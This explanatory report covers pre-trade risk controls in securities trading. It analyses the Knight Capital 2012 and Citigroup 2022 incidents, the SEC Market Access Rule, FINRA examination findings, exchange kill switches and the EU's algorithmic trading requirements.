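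Such a chip is well suited to adding an order to a running total or comparing its price with a quote. A language model is far too slow. In a simulated trading benchmark that *Exstill* also cites, a model took between 0.71 and 1.30 seconds per decision, and even the shorter time is about 50 million times the record.

This pressure has helped to keep pre-trade checks narrow. If a broker tried to judge a customer's motives or study months of trading before letting an order through, it would have to delay the order, and customers who rely on speed would leave. The SEC lets brokers do this surveillance later, so it doesn't hold up the order.

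Pressure for speed can also make the checks worse. Theo Hildyard, a product manager at the software company Progress, asked in Markets Media whether controls could ever be truly effective if firms kept making them "as quick—and therefore simple—as possible". Before 2010, the same pressure had led some brokers to remove the checks. The rule prevents that, but a broker can still be tempted to choose a crude duplicate check, or to split a credit limit between markets because a shared total would be slower.

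The pressure to check orders quickly also varies between customers. A pension fund buying shares over several days would hardly notice a check that took a tenth of a second, so its broker could examine each order much more closely. For these customers, the need for speed does little to keep the gate simple, and the gate's remit depends more on what the broker chooses to check and what regulators require.

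## Knight Capital 2012: an account limit that could not stop orders

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker based in Jersey City, flooded US markets with unwanted orders. Knight had been subject to the Market Access Rule for just over a year, and its trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In about 45 minutes, the software built up positions worth billions of dollars, which ultimately cost Knight more than $460 million. The SEC set out the morning's events in its 2013 order against Knight, which settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

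### How a retired function restarted

Knight sent many of its orders to the market through a router called SMARS. The router received a customer's order, the "parent", and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues until it had filled the parent.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. The SEC had approved it only on 3 July. To take part, Knight wrote new code for the router that was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

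Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code. SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight updated them in stages from 27 July. A technician missed the eighth server, where setting the flag to "yes" still activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The change left Power Peg with no way to stop when the parent order was full. For a customer's order of 500 shares, it might send five orders for 100 shares each and, after all five had traded, send a sixth and a seventh.

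If the counter had still worked, the missed server would probably have stopped once it had filled the orders. The broken function would not have run at all if the technician had updated all eight servers.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

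Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so orders carrying the flag set off Power Peg on those servers too.

The exchange's chief executive said the exchange had contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. But nobody at the firm stopped the program for more than half an hour, as Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Traders they interviewed were baffled, because firms like Knight usually have a switch that halts trading immediately.

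In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

Knight first announced a loss of $440 million. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* later put the loss at $457.6 million and shareholders' losses at 70% of their equity in the firm. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount, and emergency financing kept Knight open. In July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO, the trading firm that had commented on the SEC's proposed rule.

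### The checks Knight had

Knight checked for erroneous orders in several places, including the system through which customers sent them, but all of these checks came before its router, SMARS. The 212 orders were small and genuine, so the checks correctly let them through. The fault arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out.

A price cap kept the router's orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price at the time the parent order arrived. But it did not cover orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, and the 212 orders were all of this kind. The cap would have been a weak defence anyway, because Power Peg's main error was in how many shares it traded, and a price cap does not limit quantity until the price has moved a long way.

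Knight also had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., a separate set of orders, meant for pre-market trading, caused one of its systems to send staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who had followed up on the first ones would have had almost an hour and a half before the opening to find the missed server.

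### A $2 million limit with nothing attached to it

When the router's trades came back, Knight's systems could not match them to any unfilled customer order. They put the shares in a holding account called the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. The limit was on the gross position, meaning that shares owned and shares sold short both counted towards it. By the end the gross position was

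$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

or more than 3,300 times the limit. The router kept sending orders because Knight had not connected the limit to order entry. Knight knew how to build such a connection, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much money.

Knight relied instead on people watching a screen called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the 33 Account at the opening. PMON did not display the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made some of its figures wrong. PMON was weaker than even a basic alarm because it raised no automatic alerts.

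A connected limit would have acted very quickly. Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so the average pace was

$6.65 billion / 2,700 = about $2.5 million a second

At that pace, the account would have reached $2 million in about a second, assuming it started empty and the position grew evenly. The growth probably wasn't even. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it by the third, and six times greater at its peak at 9:58. But even if Knight had begun trading at a twentieth of the average pace, the account would have reached its limit in about 16 seconds.

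Knight's loss was about 7% of the gross position. On $2 million, the same percentage would have been about $140,000.

Making that limit a hard block would have caused problems, though. The 33 Account collected shares from several sources, and that morning staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. An automatic block would have had the same difficulty, so it might have had to halt every system that fed the account, perhaps over an ordinary mismatch unrelated to the router.

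The SEC's broader criticism was that Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders, and that the 33 Account did not count towards one. A firm-wide limit would have been far higher than $2 million and less likely to stop normal business. If it had been $100 million, for example, the router would have reached it in about 40 seconds at its average pace, and a 7% loss would have been $7 million.

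### The last point before the market

The SEC found that Knight needed a check "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". If software can create or change orders after the final check, those orders reach the market unchecked. SMARS did this kind of work, because its purpose was to turn one order into many.

The SEC's example of a suitable check was comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. For the customer who wanted 500 shares, the check would add up the child orders and block any that took the total above 500. It would work without information about Power Peg or the missed server, so it would also catch faults that nobody had thought of.

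The comparison has to be separate from the router. Power Peg's counter once did a similar job, but it was part of the code it was supposed to restrain, and a change to that code disabled it. The petrol tank has the same problem if its trip reads the same gauge as the ordinary controls. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

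A final check would also have had to deal with short sales. Many of the router's unwanted orders were also unlawful, because they were short sales that Knight had labelled as ordinary sales without first making sure it could borrow the shares.

Runaway programs were common at the time. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges and their suppliers. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading for themselves and every exchange had experienced at least one runaway program. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which do not stop every erroneous order.

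The Chicago Fed suggested four controls that might have contained Knight's loss: a cap on the number of orders in a given period, a kill switch, a limit on the day's position and a limit on losses. It also found that sometimes no single firm or exchange could see a trader's whole exposure. Checking orders at the last point before they reach the market has this drawback, because a broker with several routers has several such points, and a check at each one covers only the orders that pass through it. That check can easily compare child orders with their parent, but a firm-wide limit needs a total from all the routers.

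Knight still appears as a case study in writing about AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws four lessons from it: verify new code on every server, delete unused code, deal with alerts properly and automate the return to an earlier version. The first three might well have prevented the accident. The fourth could have made it worse, because going back to the earlier version spread Power Peg to the other seven servers. None of the four is a gate that would have blocked orders if the router had gone wrong for some other reason.

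### What the SEC found lacking

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost in the market. The SEC also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, capital limits and incident response.

Besides the missing checks, the SEC criticised how Knight had reviewed its controls. Before the rule took effect, staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was incomplete and left out an important market-making desk until July 2012.

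Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when the same desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices as trading opened on a Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

In March 2012, the chief executive signed an annual certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than certifying, as required, that the controls did comply. The chief executive did not notice this drafting mistake. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that Knight was complying.

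### Whether the findings widened the rule

The SEC relied on the rule's specific list of financial checks for its findings about the router and the capital limits. That list does not cover how a broker installs software or responds to an emergency, so for those failings the SEC relied on a general clause requiring brokers to manage the "financial, regulatory, and other risks" of market access. The SEC said that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

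According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, several of the SEC's findings "seem to evoke" Regulation SCI, which the SEC had proposed in March 2013 to govern how certain market participants develop, test and maintain critical systems. The SEC had not yet adopted the regulation, and the proposal would not have covered brokers in general. A year later, lawyers at the same firm still found parts of the Market Access Rule "not entirely clear" (Newman, Mitchell and colleagues, *Recent regulatory developments provide some clarifications regarding the market access rule*).

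However, the SEC's reading has good support in the 2010 release. In the release, as published in the Federal Register, the SEC gives operational risks as an example of the "other risks" and expects a broker's controls to detect malfunctions in automated trading systems. In a passage on routing brokers, it also mentions that checks should apply immediately before an order reaches the exchange. According to *SEC* (2012), a notice from the law firm CMS, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said days after the accident that existing rules already required brokers who trade by computer to check their systems.

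The SEC therefore seems to have applied the general clause without stretching it, although the clause gave brokers little idea of what it required. A broker could infer from the text that software failures counted, but not that the SEC would expect a second technician to check an installation. IEC 61511 also covers how people test and change a trip, but it sets out those duties in advance. No court considered whether the SEC's reading was right, because Knight settled. The SEC could have penalised Knight without the general clause, since the missing router check and capital limit each broke a specific requirement.

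The case did not give brokers' checks a new reason to refuse a customer's order. The findings on installation and emergencies concern the people who maintain the software. One finding, which WilmerHale linked to Regulation SCI, does concern the gate itself. Knight had no procedure for halting its SMARS router when it behaved abnormally. Halting a router is a much bigger step than refusing an order. SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so a false alarm would have held up many good orders. Knight would have had to decide beforehand how abnormal the router's output must be to justify a halt.

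## Citigroup 2022: warnings that a trader could click through

Unlike Knight's account limit, Citigroup's limits in London were connected to its orders, and on 2 May 2022 they stopped more than half of a mistaken $444 billion order to sell shares. A trader clicked through the warnings on the rest, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the same trader noticed the error and cancelled the order.

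Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises whether large firms are run safely. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through each control.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader's desk sold clients products that track share prices, and bought or sold the shares to offset the risk. On the morning of the incident, which was a public holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, the trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders in many stocks sent together.

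The order entry system, PTE, let traders enter the size of a basket either in dollars or in units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the basket's value in one field on the screen. This field normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them. If the field had stayed blank when the price was missing, it would not have falsely reassured the trader.

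### Two pop-up windows

A trader could override PTE's soft blocks but not its hard blocks. The table gives the main limits on order size.

| What the system checked | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | None |
| Value of the order in one stock | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | None on this route |

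A further hard block stopped any order for more than 200 million shares in one stock.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard blocks. It showed 18 lines at a time, so the full list filled 40 screens. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down first, and chose to override. The system cancelled the 58 orders that had hit a hard block and let the other 291 continue.

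The basket had also exceeded the $100 million soft limit on its total value. The warning for that limit was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the total.

A second window then asked for final confirmation. It correctly showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Both windows relied on the same person, who had just seen what looked like the right figure. They were not independent layers of protection, because a single mistaken belief could defeat both.

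### What happened to the $444 billion

The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. The trader had chosen an algorithm that splits each order into small pieces and sells them over the day.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
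| Refused by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators' notices give $248 billion as the value of orders stopped and $196 billion as the value passed on, while the FCA's press release gives $255 billion and $189 billion. The $7 billion difference comes from seven orders that CitiSmart refused because data was missing or the exchange was closed for the holiday, so $248 billion is the better measure of what the size limits stopped.

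In just under 14 minutes, Citigroup sold only 0.7% of the $189 billion. Suspensions held back many of the orders, and the algorithm's slow schedule gave the trader time to find the mistake.

The sales still coincided with a sharp fall in share prices. An index of European shares outside Britain dropped to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident* reports falls of about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, which lasted about seven minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

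### Alerts that nobody acted on

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to watch for trouble during trading. One of the first team's posts had been unfilled for a year, and a desk that normally watched outside clients' orders was covering for the team that morning. The handover took place at 08:48.

Eight minutes later, 284 alerts reached the covering desk's monitoring system within six seconds. Each was for an order above $25 million, and the system showed that all the orders came from one trader. The desk did not pass the alerts on. It was soon answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other trading desks and checked the news to find the cause.

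The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, which hid most of the value involved. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. Citigroup should have had a position of about $1.1 billion that gained if shares rose. The risk system instead showed a fast-growing $800 million position that gained if they fell. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, roughly 15 minutes after entering the basket.

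### The missing limits

The most important gap was the lack of a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but Citigroup never extended it to the European version of PTE. That block would have cancelled the whole basket.

The limit on each stock was too high to make up for this. The average order in the mistaken basket was

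$444 billion / 349 = about $1.3 billion

which is below $2 billion. In the basket the trader intended, the average would have been about $166,000, so an order could be 12,000 times its proper size and still pass.

Citigroup cut this limit to $250 million three days after the accident. At that level, the 291 orders that got through could have been worth at most 291 × $250 million, or about $73 billion, instead of $196 billion. A limit on each stock helps, but it cannot replace a limit on the total, because a basket of hundreds of stocks can be very large even if every order in it passes.

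The third gap was that a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily trading applied only to orders that went to exchanges without passing through CitiSmart's algorithms. Orders that used the algorithms faced only the 30% soft block. Both regulators concluded that the 95% limit would have stopped every order in the basket.

By 13 May, 11 days after the accident, Citigroup had added the 95% limit to this route and a $4 billion hard block on baskets. Citigroup already checked orders by value and by share of daily trading, and these changes applied the same grounds for refusal to orders that the earlier checks had missed.

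### Earlier warnings

Citigroup had heard about weaknesses in its trading controls for four years. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists warnings from its own supervisors, Citigroup's auditors and Citigroup's compliance staff, including these:

- In August 2020, internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders in the region had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE. They warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market.
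- In the same month, the regulator wrote to firms about the importance of automatic hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup's self-assessment, finished in March 2021, found weaknesses on all 11 issues in the letter.
- In November 2020, supervisors told Citigroup that it had too few preventive controls, including pre-trade checks.
- In November 2021, they told Citigroup that its controls still fell short.

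Citigroup had already had smaller accidents. In May 2021, one of its systems sent an exchange more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second. Four months earlier, staff had switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug had also switched off the check for repeated orders. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did.

The regulator accepts that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found. But none of the warnings described in the regulator's notice was about the missing limit on baskets. Testing existing controls does not readily reveal that one is missing, and Knight's review had the same weakness. Following a trial order from entry to exchange could have exposed the gap, but Citigroup only tested each system separately.

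### The fines

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

The two fines total about £61.6 million, more than the $48 million Citigroup lost on the trades. Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss.

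Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12.975 million for lacking effective limits (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The Helsinki and Stockholm exchanges fined it smaller amounts.

### Why traders dismiss warnings

Soft blocks work only if people take them seriously, and traders on this desk had reason not to. In November 2020, one trader closed a warning in the same kind of pop-up and sent out a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. This time the warning was correct, because a software update had applied clients' price limits to the bank's own trades. Citigroup had a minor loss.

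An example with invented figures shows how traders can get into the habit of dismissing warnings unread. If a desk sees 1,000 warning windows a year and makes one serious mistake every two years, a trader who dismisses every window unread will be right 1,999 times out of 2,000 and save time each time.

Habit may be only part of the reason the trader clicked through the warnings in May 2022. The regulators found that the trader did not realise there was a mistake, and the misleading figure of −58,000,000 would have made any warning easier to dismiss. The window's design also mattered, because a single click overrode every soft block.

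### Hard blocks and their cost

A hard block works even when nobody is paying attention, but it can stop a good trade. The basket on 2 May was meant to reduce risk. If a hard block had wrongly refused such a trade while Citigroup had $1.1 billion of exposure, a 1% fall in the market would have cost the bank about $11 million. Hard blocks on single stocks can also stop some of a basket's orders and let the others trade, which leaves the bank with a lopsided hedge.

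How often a hard block refuses legitimate orders depends heavily on where the limit is. The $4 billion block in New York was 69 times the size of the basket the trader intended, so it would rarely have interfered with baskets of that size, but it would still have stopped one of $444 billion. A limit that high could have given Citigroup nearly all the protection a hard block can offer against errors this large, with very few false refusals.

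A high hard limit does little to stop smaller mistakes. An error that turned $58 million into $3.9 billion, almost three times what Citigroup sold on 2 May, would pass the New York block. Lowering the limit enough to catch every such error would stop more legitimate trades, so soft blocks are still useful below the limit. Citigroup's mistake was to rely on soft blocks for baskets of any size above $100 million.

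The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2024), began a review of firms' pre-trade checks after the crash. Its later guidance, published by the Dutch regulator AFM, treats hard blocks as compulsory for firms that trade by algorithm and soft blocks as strongly recommended. It suggests that traders should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details.

A trader who had confused units with dollars might type 58 million again if asked to re-enter the quantity. A system that asked for the expected value in dollars could compare the answer, $58 million, with its own total of $444 billion and refuse to continue.

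The guidance also recommends alerting monitoring staff when an order sets off several soft blocks. Involving a second person would address a criticism from the Helsinki exchange's disciplinary committee, which, according to Finextra, thought controls were inadequate if a single trader could bypass one warning after another. But monitoring staff can be overwhelmed too, as the 284 alerts showed. One alert giving the basket's total value would have been much harder to miss.

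### Keeping limits up to date

CitiSmart could suspend an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup set this limit at 5% in 2015 and raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the COVID pandemic made prices more volatile. The increase was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years.

On 2 May 2022 the 15% limit suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% limit within days. If the 2020 increase had come with an expiry date, someone would have had to justify keeping the higher limit.

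Who can change a limit matters as much as its level. In a separate Citigroup system for quoting prices, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders did not know they needed approval. Under the EU guidance, a limit that the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. Traders may not get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces, and risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to it.

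## How trading checks have grown since 2010, and an expansion that was dropped

The Market Access Rule imposes the same duties today as in 2010, but the examiners who enforce it now expect more of brokers. Exchanges have also added their own checks. In 2015 the US futures regulator proposed going much further with Regulation AT, but it abandoned the proposal in 2020.

### The text of the rule

The rule fills about two pages of the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker must have controls and procedures "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of market access. The wording of this duty was the same when the SEC reprinted that paragraph in June 2026.

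The wording sets no numbers for "reasonably designed" or for "appropriate" limits on credit, price and size, so the requirements can grow over time. A limit that a broker could defend in 2011 may look careless now because trading is faster or because other brokers have found better methods.

The SEC can exempt a broker from the rule by order, but the rule gives it no power to add duties that way. To add duties, the SEC would normally have to propose an amendment and invite comments.

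The SEC has now proposed one amendment to the market access rule, as a by-product of another reform. In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the SEC proposes to repeal Rule 611, which restricts trading at prices worse than those displayed on other markets. It would also delete the market access exemption for brokers that route share orders to comply with Rule 611, and keep only the equivalent exemption for options.

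The SEC classes the proposal as deregulatory, yet a broker that kept routing shares for an exchange would have to run the full set of checks. The number of orders affected is hard to estimate, because exchanges would have less reason to route orders elsewhere. The comment period closed on 17 August. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects Rule 611 to end in the first quarter of 2027. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) also gives early 2027 as a possible date.

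### What FINRA's examiners look for

FINRA inspects brokers and publishes an annual report listing weaknesses it has seen, called "findings", and things that some firms do well, called "effective practices". When FINRA moves an item from effective practices to findings, it signals to brokers that examiners may now criticise them for leaving it out.

The table compares the reports for 2021, 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The contents page of the 2023 report lists no market access section (FINRA, 2023), so a change that first appears in 2024 may be a year older. FINRA may still have considered market access important in 2023, since it warns that a topic can still matter after it has dropped out of a report (FINRA, 2025).

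| Topic | Place in FINRA's reports | Wording in the 2010 rule | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Finding in 2021 | Covers "securities" on an exchange or ATS | Original duty |
| Third-party tools | Finding in 2021, widened in 2026 | "Direct and exclusive control" | Original duty |
| Liquidity data | Finding in 2024 | "Appropriate" price and size limits | New reading |
| Message traffic across venues | Finding in 2025 | Not mentioned | New reading |
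| Review for manipulation after trading | Effective practice in 2021, finding in 2025 | Surveillance staff must receive trade reports | New reading |
| Market impact | Effective practice in 2024, never a finding | Checks "over a short period of time" | Possible new ground for refusal, still optional |

The SEC never limited the rule to shares, so applying it to bonds is not an extension. FINRA's 2021 report criticised brokers that had no order limits on some trading venues, especially for bonds. It also described firms that let a venue set their limits for bond orders, and some of these firms did not know what the limits were.

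Until 2025 this criticism concerned bond orders on alternative trading systems. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) extends it to all orders and to exchanges. Brokers have been responsible for their own limits since 2010, so FINRA was applying the original duty to more orders and venues.

### Liquidity and market impact

Since 2024, FINRA has criticised brokers that set price and size limits without considering how much of a stock trades and how quickly buyers and sellers return after a large order. For example, a broker might refuse any order for more than 100,000 shares. An order of that size is 0.2% of a day's trading in a stock that trades 50 million shares a day, but two and a half days' trading in one that trades 40,000, where it could move the price a long way.

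The gate still refuses orders for being too large, but it needs more information to decide what counts as too large. A limit tied to trading volume can also cause false refusals, because it tightens when trading dries up, which may be when a customer most needs to sell.

Market impact checks address a different weakness. Suppose a program splits a large purchase into ten orders, and each one pushes the price up by 1%. A check that compares each order with the latest price and allows a difference of 5% will pass all ten, although the price has risen by

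1.01¹⁰ − 1 = about 10.5%

FINRA recommends comparing each order with the price before the first order. The fifth order would then be 5.1% above that price, so the check would stop it.

This check comes closest to a new ground for refusal. The customer may be able to afford the purchase and may have intended every order, so the broker would be refusing the fifth order because of the sequence's effect on the market. The rule mentions price limits "over a short period of time", which gives FINRA some textual support. As of the 2026 report, FINRA still lists the check as a good practice and does not treat its absence as a fault.

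Since 2024, FINRA has recommended having a backup source for missing data, such as the last sale or the previous day's close. This would have helped at Citigroup, where a missing price led the system to show a misleading basket value.

### Messages and manipulation

A customer can overload a market without spending much by sending and cancelling orders very quickly. If a broker allows 500 messages a second on each connection, a customer with five connections could send 400 on each, or 2,000 a second in total, without reaching any connection's limit. In its 2025 report, FINRA criticised brokers for the first time for missing this.

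The 2010 rule requires a combined credit limit for each customer, but does not mention messages. FINRA criticizes brokers for failing to assess the total number of messages, so an alert to staff might be enough. A broker that blocked orders because there were too many messages would be refusing them for a reason the rule does not list.

Reviews for manipulation take place after trading, so they do not block the orders they examine. In 2021, FINRA listed them as an effective practice for brokers that give customers access through several systems. By 2025, it treated failure to carry them out as a finding. The rule does not expressly require these reviews, but its general duty to manage regulatory risk plausibly covers them.

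FINRA's reports have had a separate section on manipulation since 2023. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists prearranged trades and front running (trading ahead of a customer's order) among the latest concerns. FINRA's 2026 report suggests that brokers' post-trade reviews should cover Regulation NMS, the set of market rules that includes Rule 611. Six months later, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611.

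### What the findings leave out

FINRA mostly criticises controls that are missing, too loose or poorly documented. Its criticism of "unreasonable" limits could cover limits that are too tight, but no finding in the five reports is specifically about a broker refusing too many good orders.

A small change in FINRA's wording fits the same pattern. In 2021 FINRA advised that limits based on a stock's average daily trading be set at "reasonably high levels", which would reduce false refusals. In its 2022 report it wrote only "reasonable levels", and it kept that wording in later reports. The change may have been routine editing, but it removed a rare hint that a limit can be too low.

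FINRA says its report "does not create any new legal or regulatory requirements or new interpretations", as quoted in the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Key Takeaways From FINRA’s 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*. The SEC staff's 2014 answers include a similar disclaimer, and the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them.

That is legally correct, but a compliance officer who reads a new finding knows what an examiner may ask next year. Adding the control is therefore sensible, even if the broker doubts that the rule requires it. A remit can grow through many such cautious decisions without anyone amending the rule.

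### Two cases about manipulation

Regulators have used the rule against brokers that did too little about market manipulation by their customers. In November 2014 Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker, admitted wrongdoing and paid the SEC a $2.44 million penalty for letting customers reach the market through trading platforms whose risk settings it did not exclusively control. Thousands of traders, many of them overseas and essentially anonymous to Wedbush, used these connections. Some of the trading showed signs of layering, in which a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders they plan to cancel.

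In December 2019, FINRA and several exchanges fined Credit Suisse's US broker $6.5 million for supervisory and market access failings. Between 2010 and 2014, trading by some of the broker's direct access customers set off more than 50,000 alerts for possible manipulation at FINRA and the exchanges. The broker had no adequate system of its own for detecting layering, wash trades (in which the same trader is on both sides) and similar practices.

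Neither case required brokers to judge a customer's intentions before letting an order through. Wedbush had broken an original duty by giving up control of the checks, and the criticism of Credit Suisse's monitoring was mainly about surveillance.

Surveillance can still affect the gate indirectly, through the broker's list of approved customers. If staff conclude that a customer is manipulating prices, they can withdraw approval, and the software will then reject any order from that customer, however ordinary. Staff make the difficult judgement and can hear the customer's explanation, so the software still only has to check a list. Withdrawing approval has a much broader effect than blocking one order, because it stops the customer from trading anything through the broker.

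### Gates at the exchanges

Exchanges offer their own checks, which apply between the broker and the market. Typical controls include limits on order size and a kill switch, which cancels a firm's waiting orders, blocks new ones, or both. The exchange runs the software and decides which settings to offer. The firm chooses its limits, as the Market Access Rule requires of any broker that relies on these tools.

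Two changes in early 2026 gave trading firms more control over risk checks. PRIA's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026), from a service that tracks federal notices, summarizes the New York Stock Exchange's filing on one of them. Floor brokers at the exchange sometimes trade under another member firm's identifier. The change would let them set risk limits and kill switch actions for that trading too, except for three controls on single orders in particular stocks, such as a list of restricted stocks. The exchange planned to introduce it by the end of June.

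The other change affects how an exchange counts trades. According to PRIA's *Cboe EDGX Eases Trader Risk Limit Controls* (2026), members of the Cboe EDGX exchange can exclude trades made in certain auctions from their risk limits, or count only a percentage of trades with particular types of counterparty. In the filing's example, a member counts only 20% of its trading with public customers. A member with a limit of 1,000 contracts that traded only with such customers could then trade

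1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 contracts

before reaching the limit. There may be good reasons for this, since a firm may consider trades with ordinary customers less dangerous than trades with faster professionals. But the stated limit no longer shows how much the firm can trade, much as a discount on open orders weakens a broker's credit limit.

US exchanges must file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The EDGX change took effect on 14 January, two weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, so outsiders could see what had changed only after it was in force.

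Limits at different gates may be inconsistent, and a kill switch at one exchange does not stop orders at another. FINRA has criticized brokers that rely on several separate systems, which suggests that someone still needs to look at the total even when there are more gates.

### The European list

The European Union put more of its requirements into the law itself. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Their systems must have:

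- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range;
- maximum values and maximum volumes for orders;
- a limit on the number of messages sent to a market;
- a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it back on;
- market and credit risk limits.

Since 2018, European regulation has explicitly required firms to block orders that exceed a message limit, a check that FINRA arrived at through an examination finding. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once in an emergency. Anyone can read in the regulation what a firm's gate must block, although the firm still chooses most of the numerical limits.

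The regulation also lets a firm override its checks and send a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

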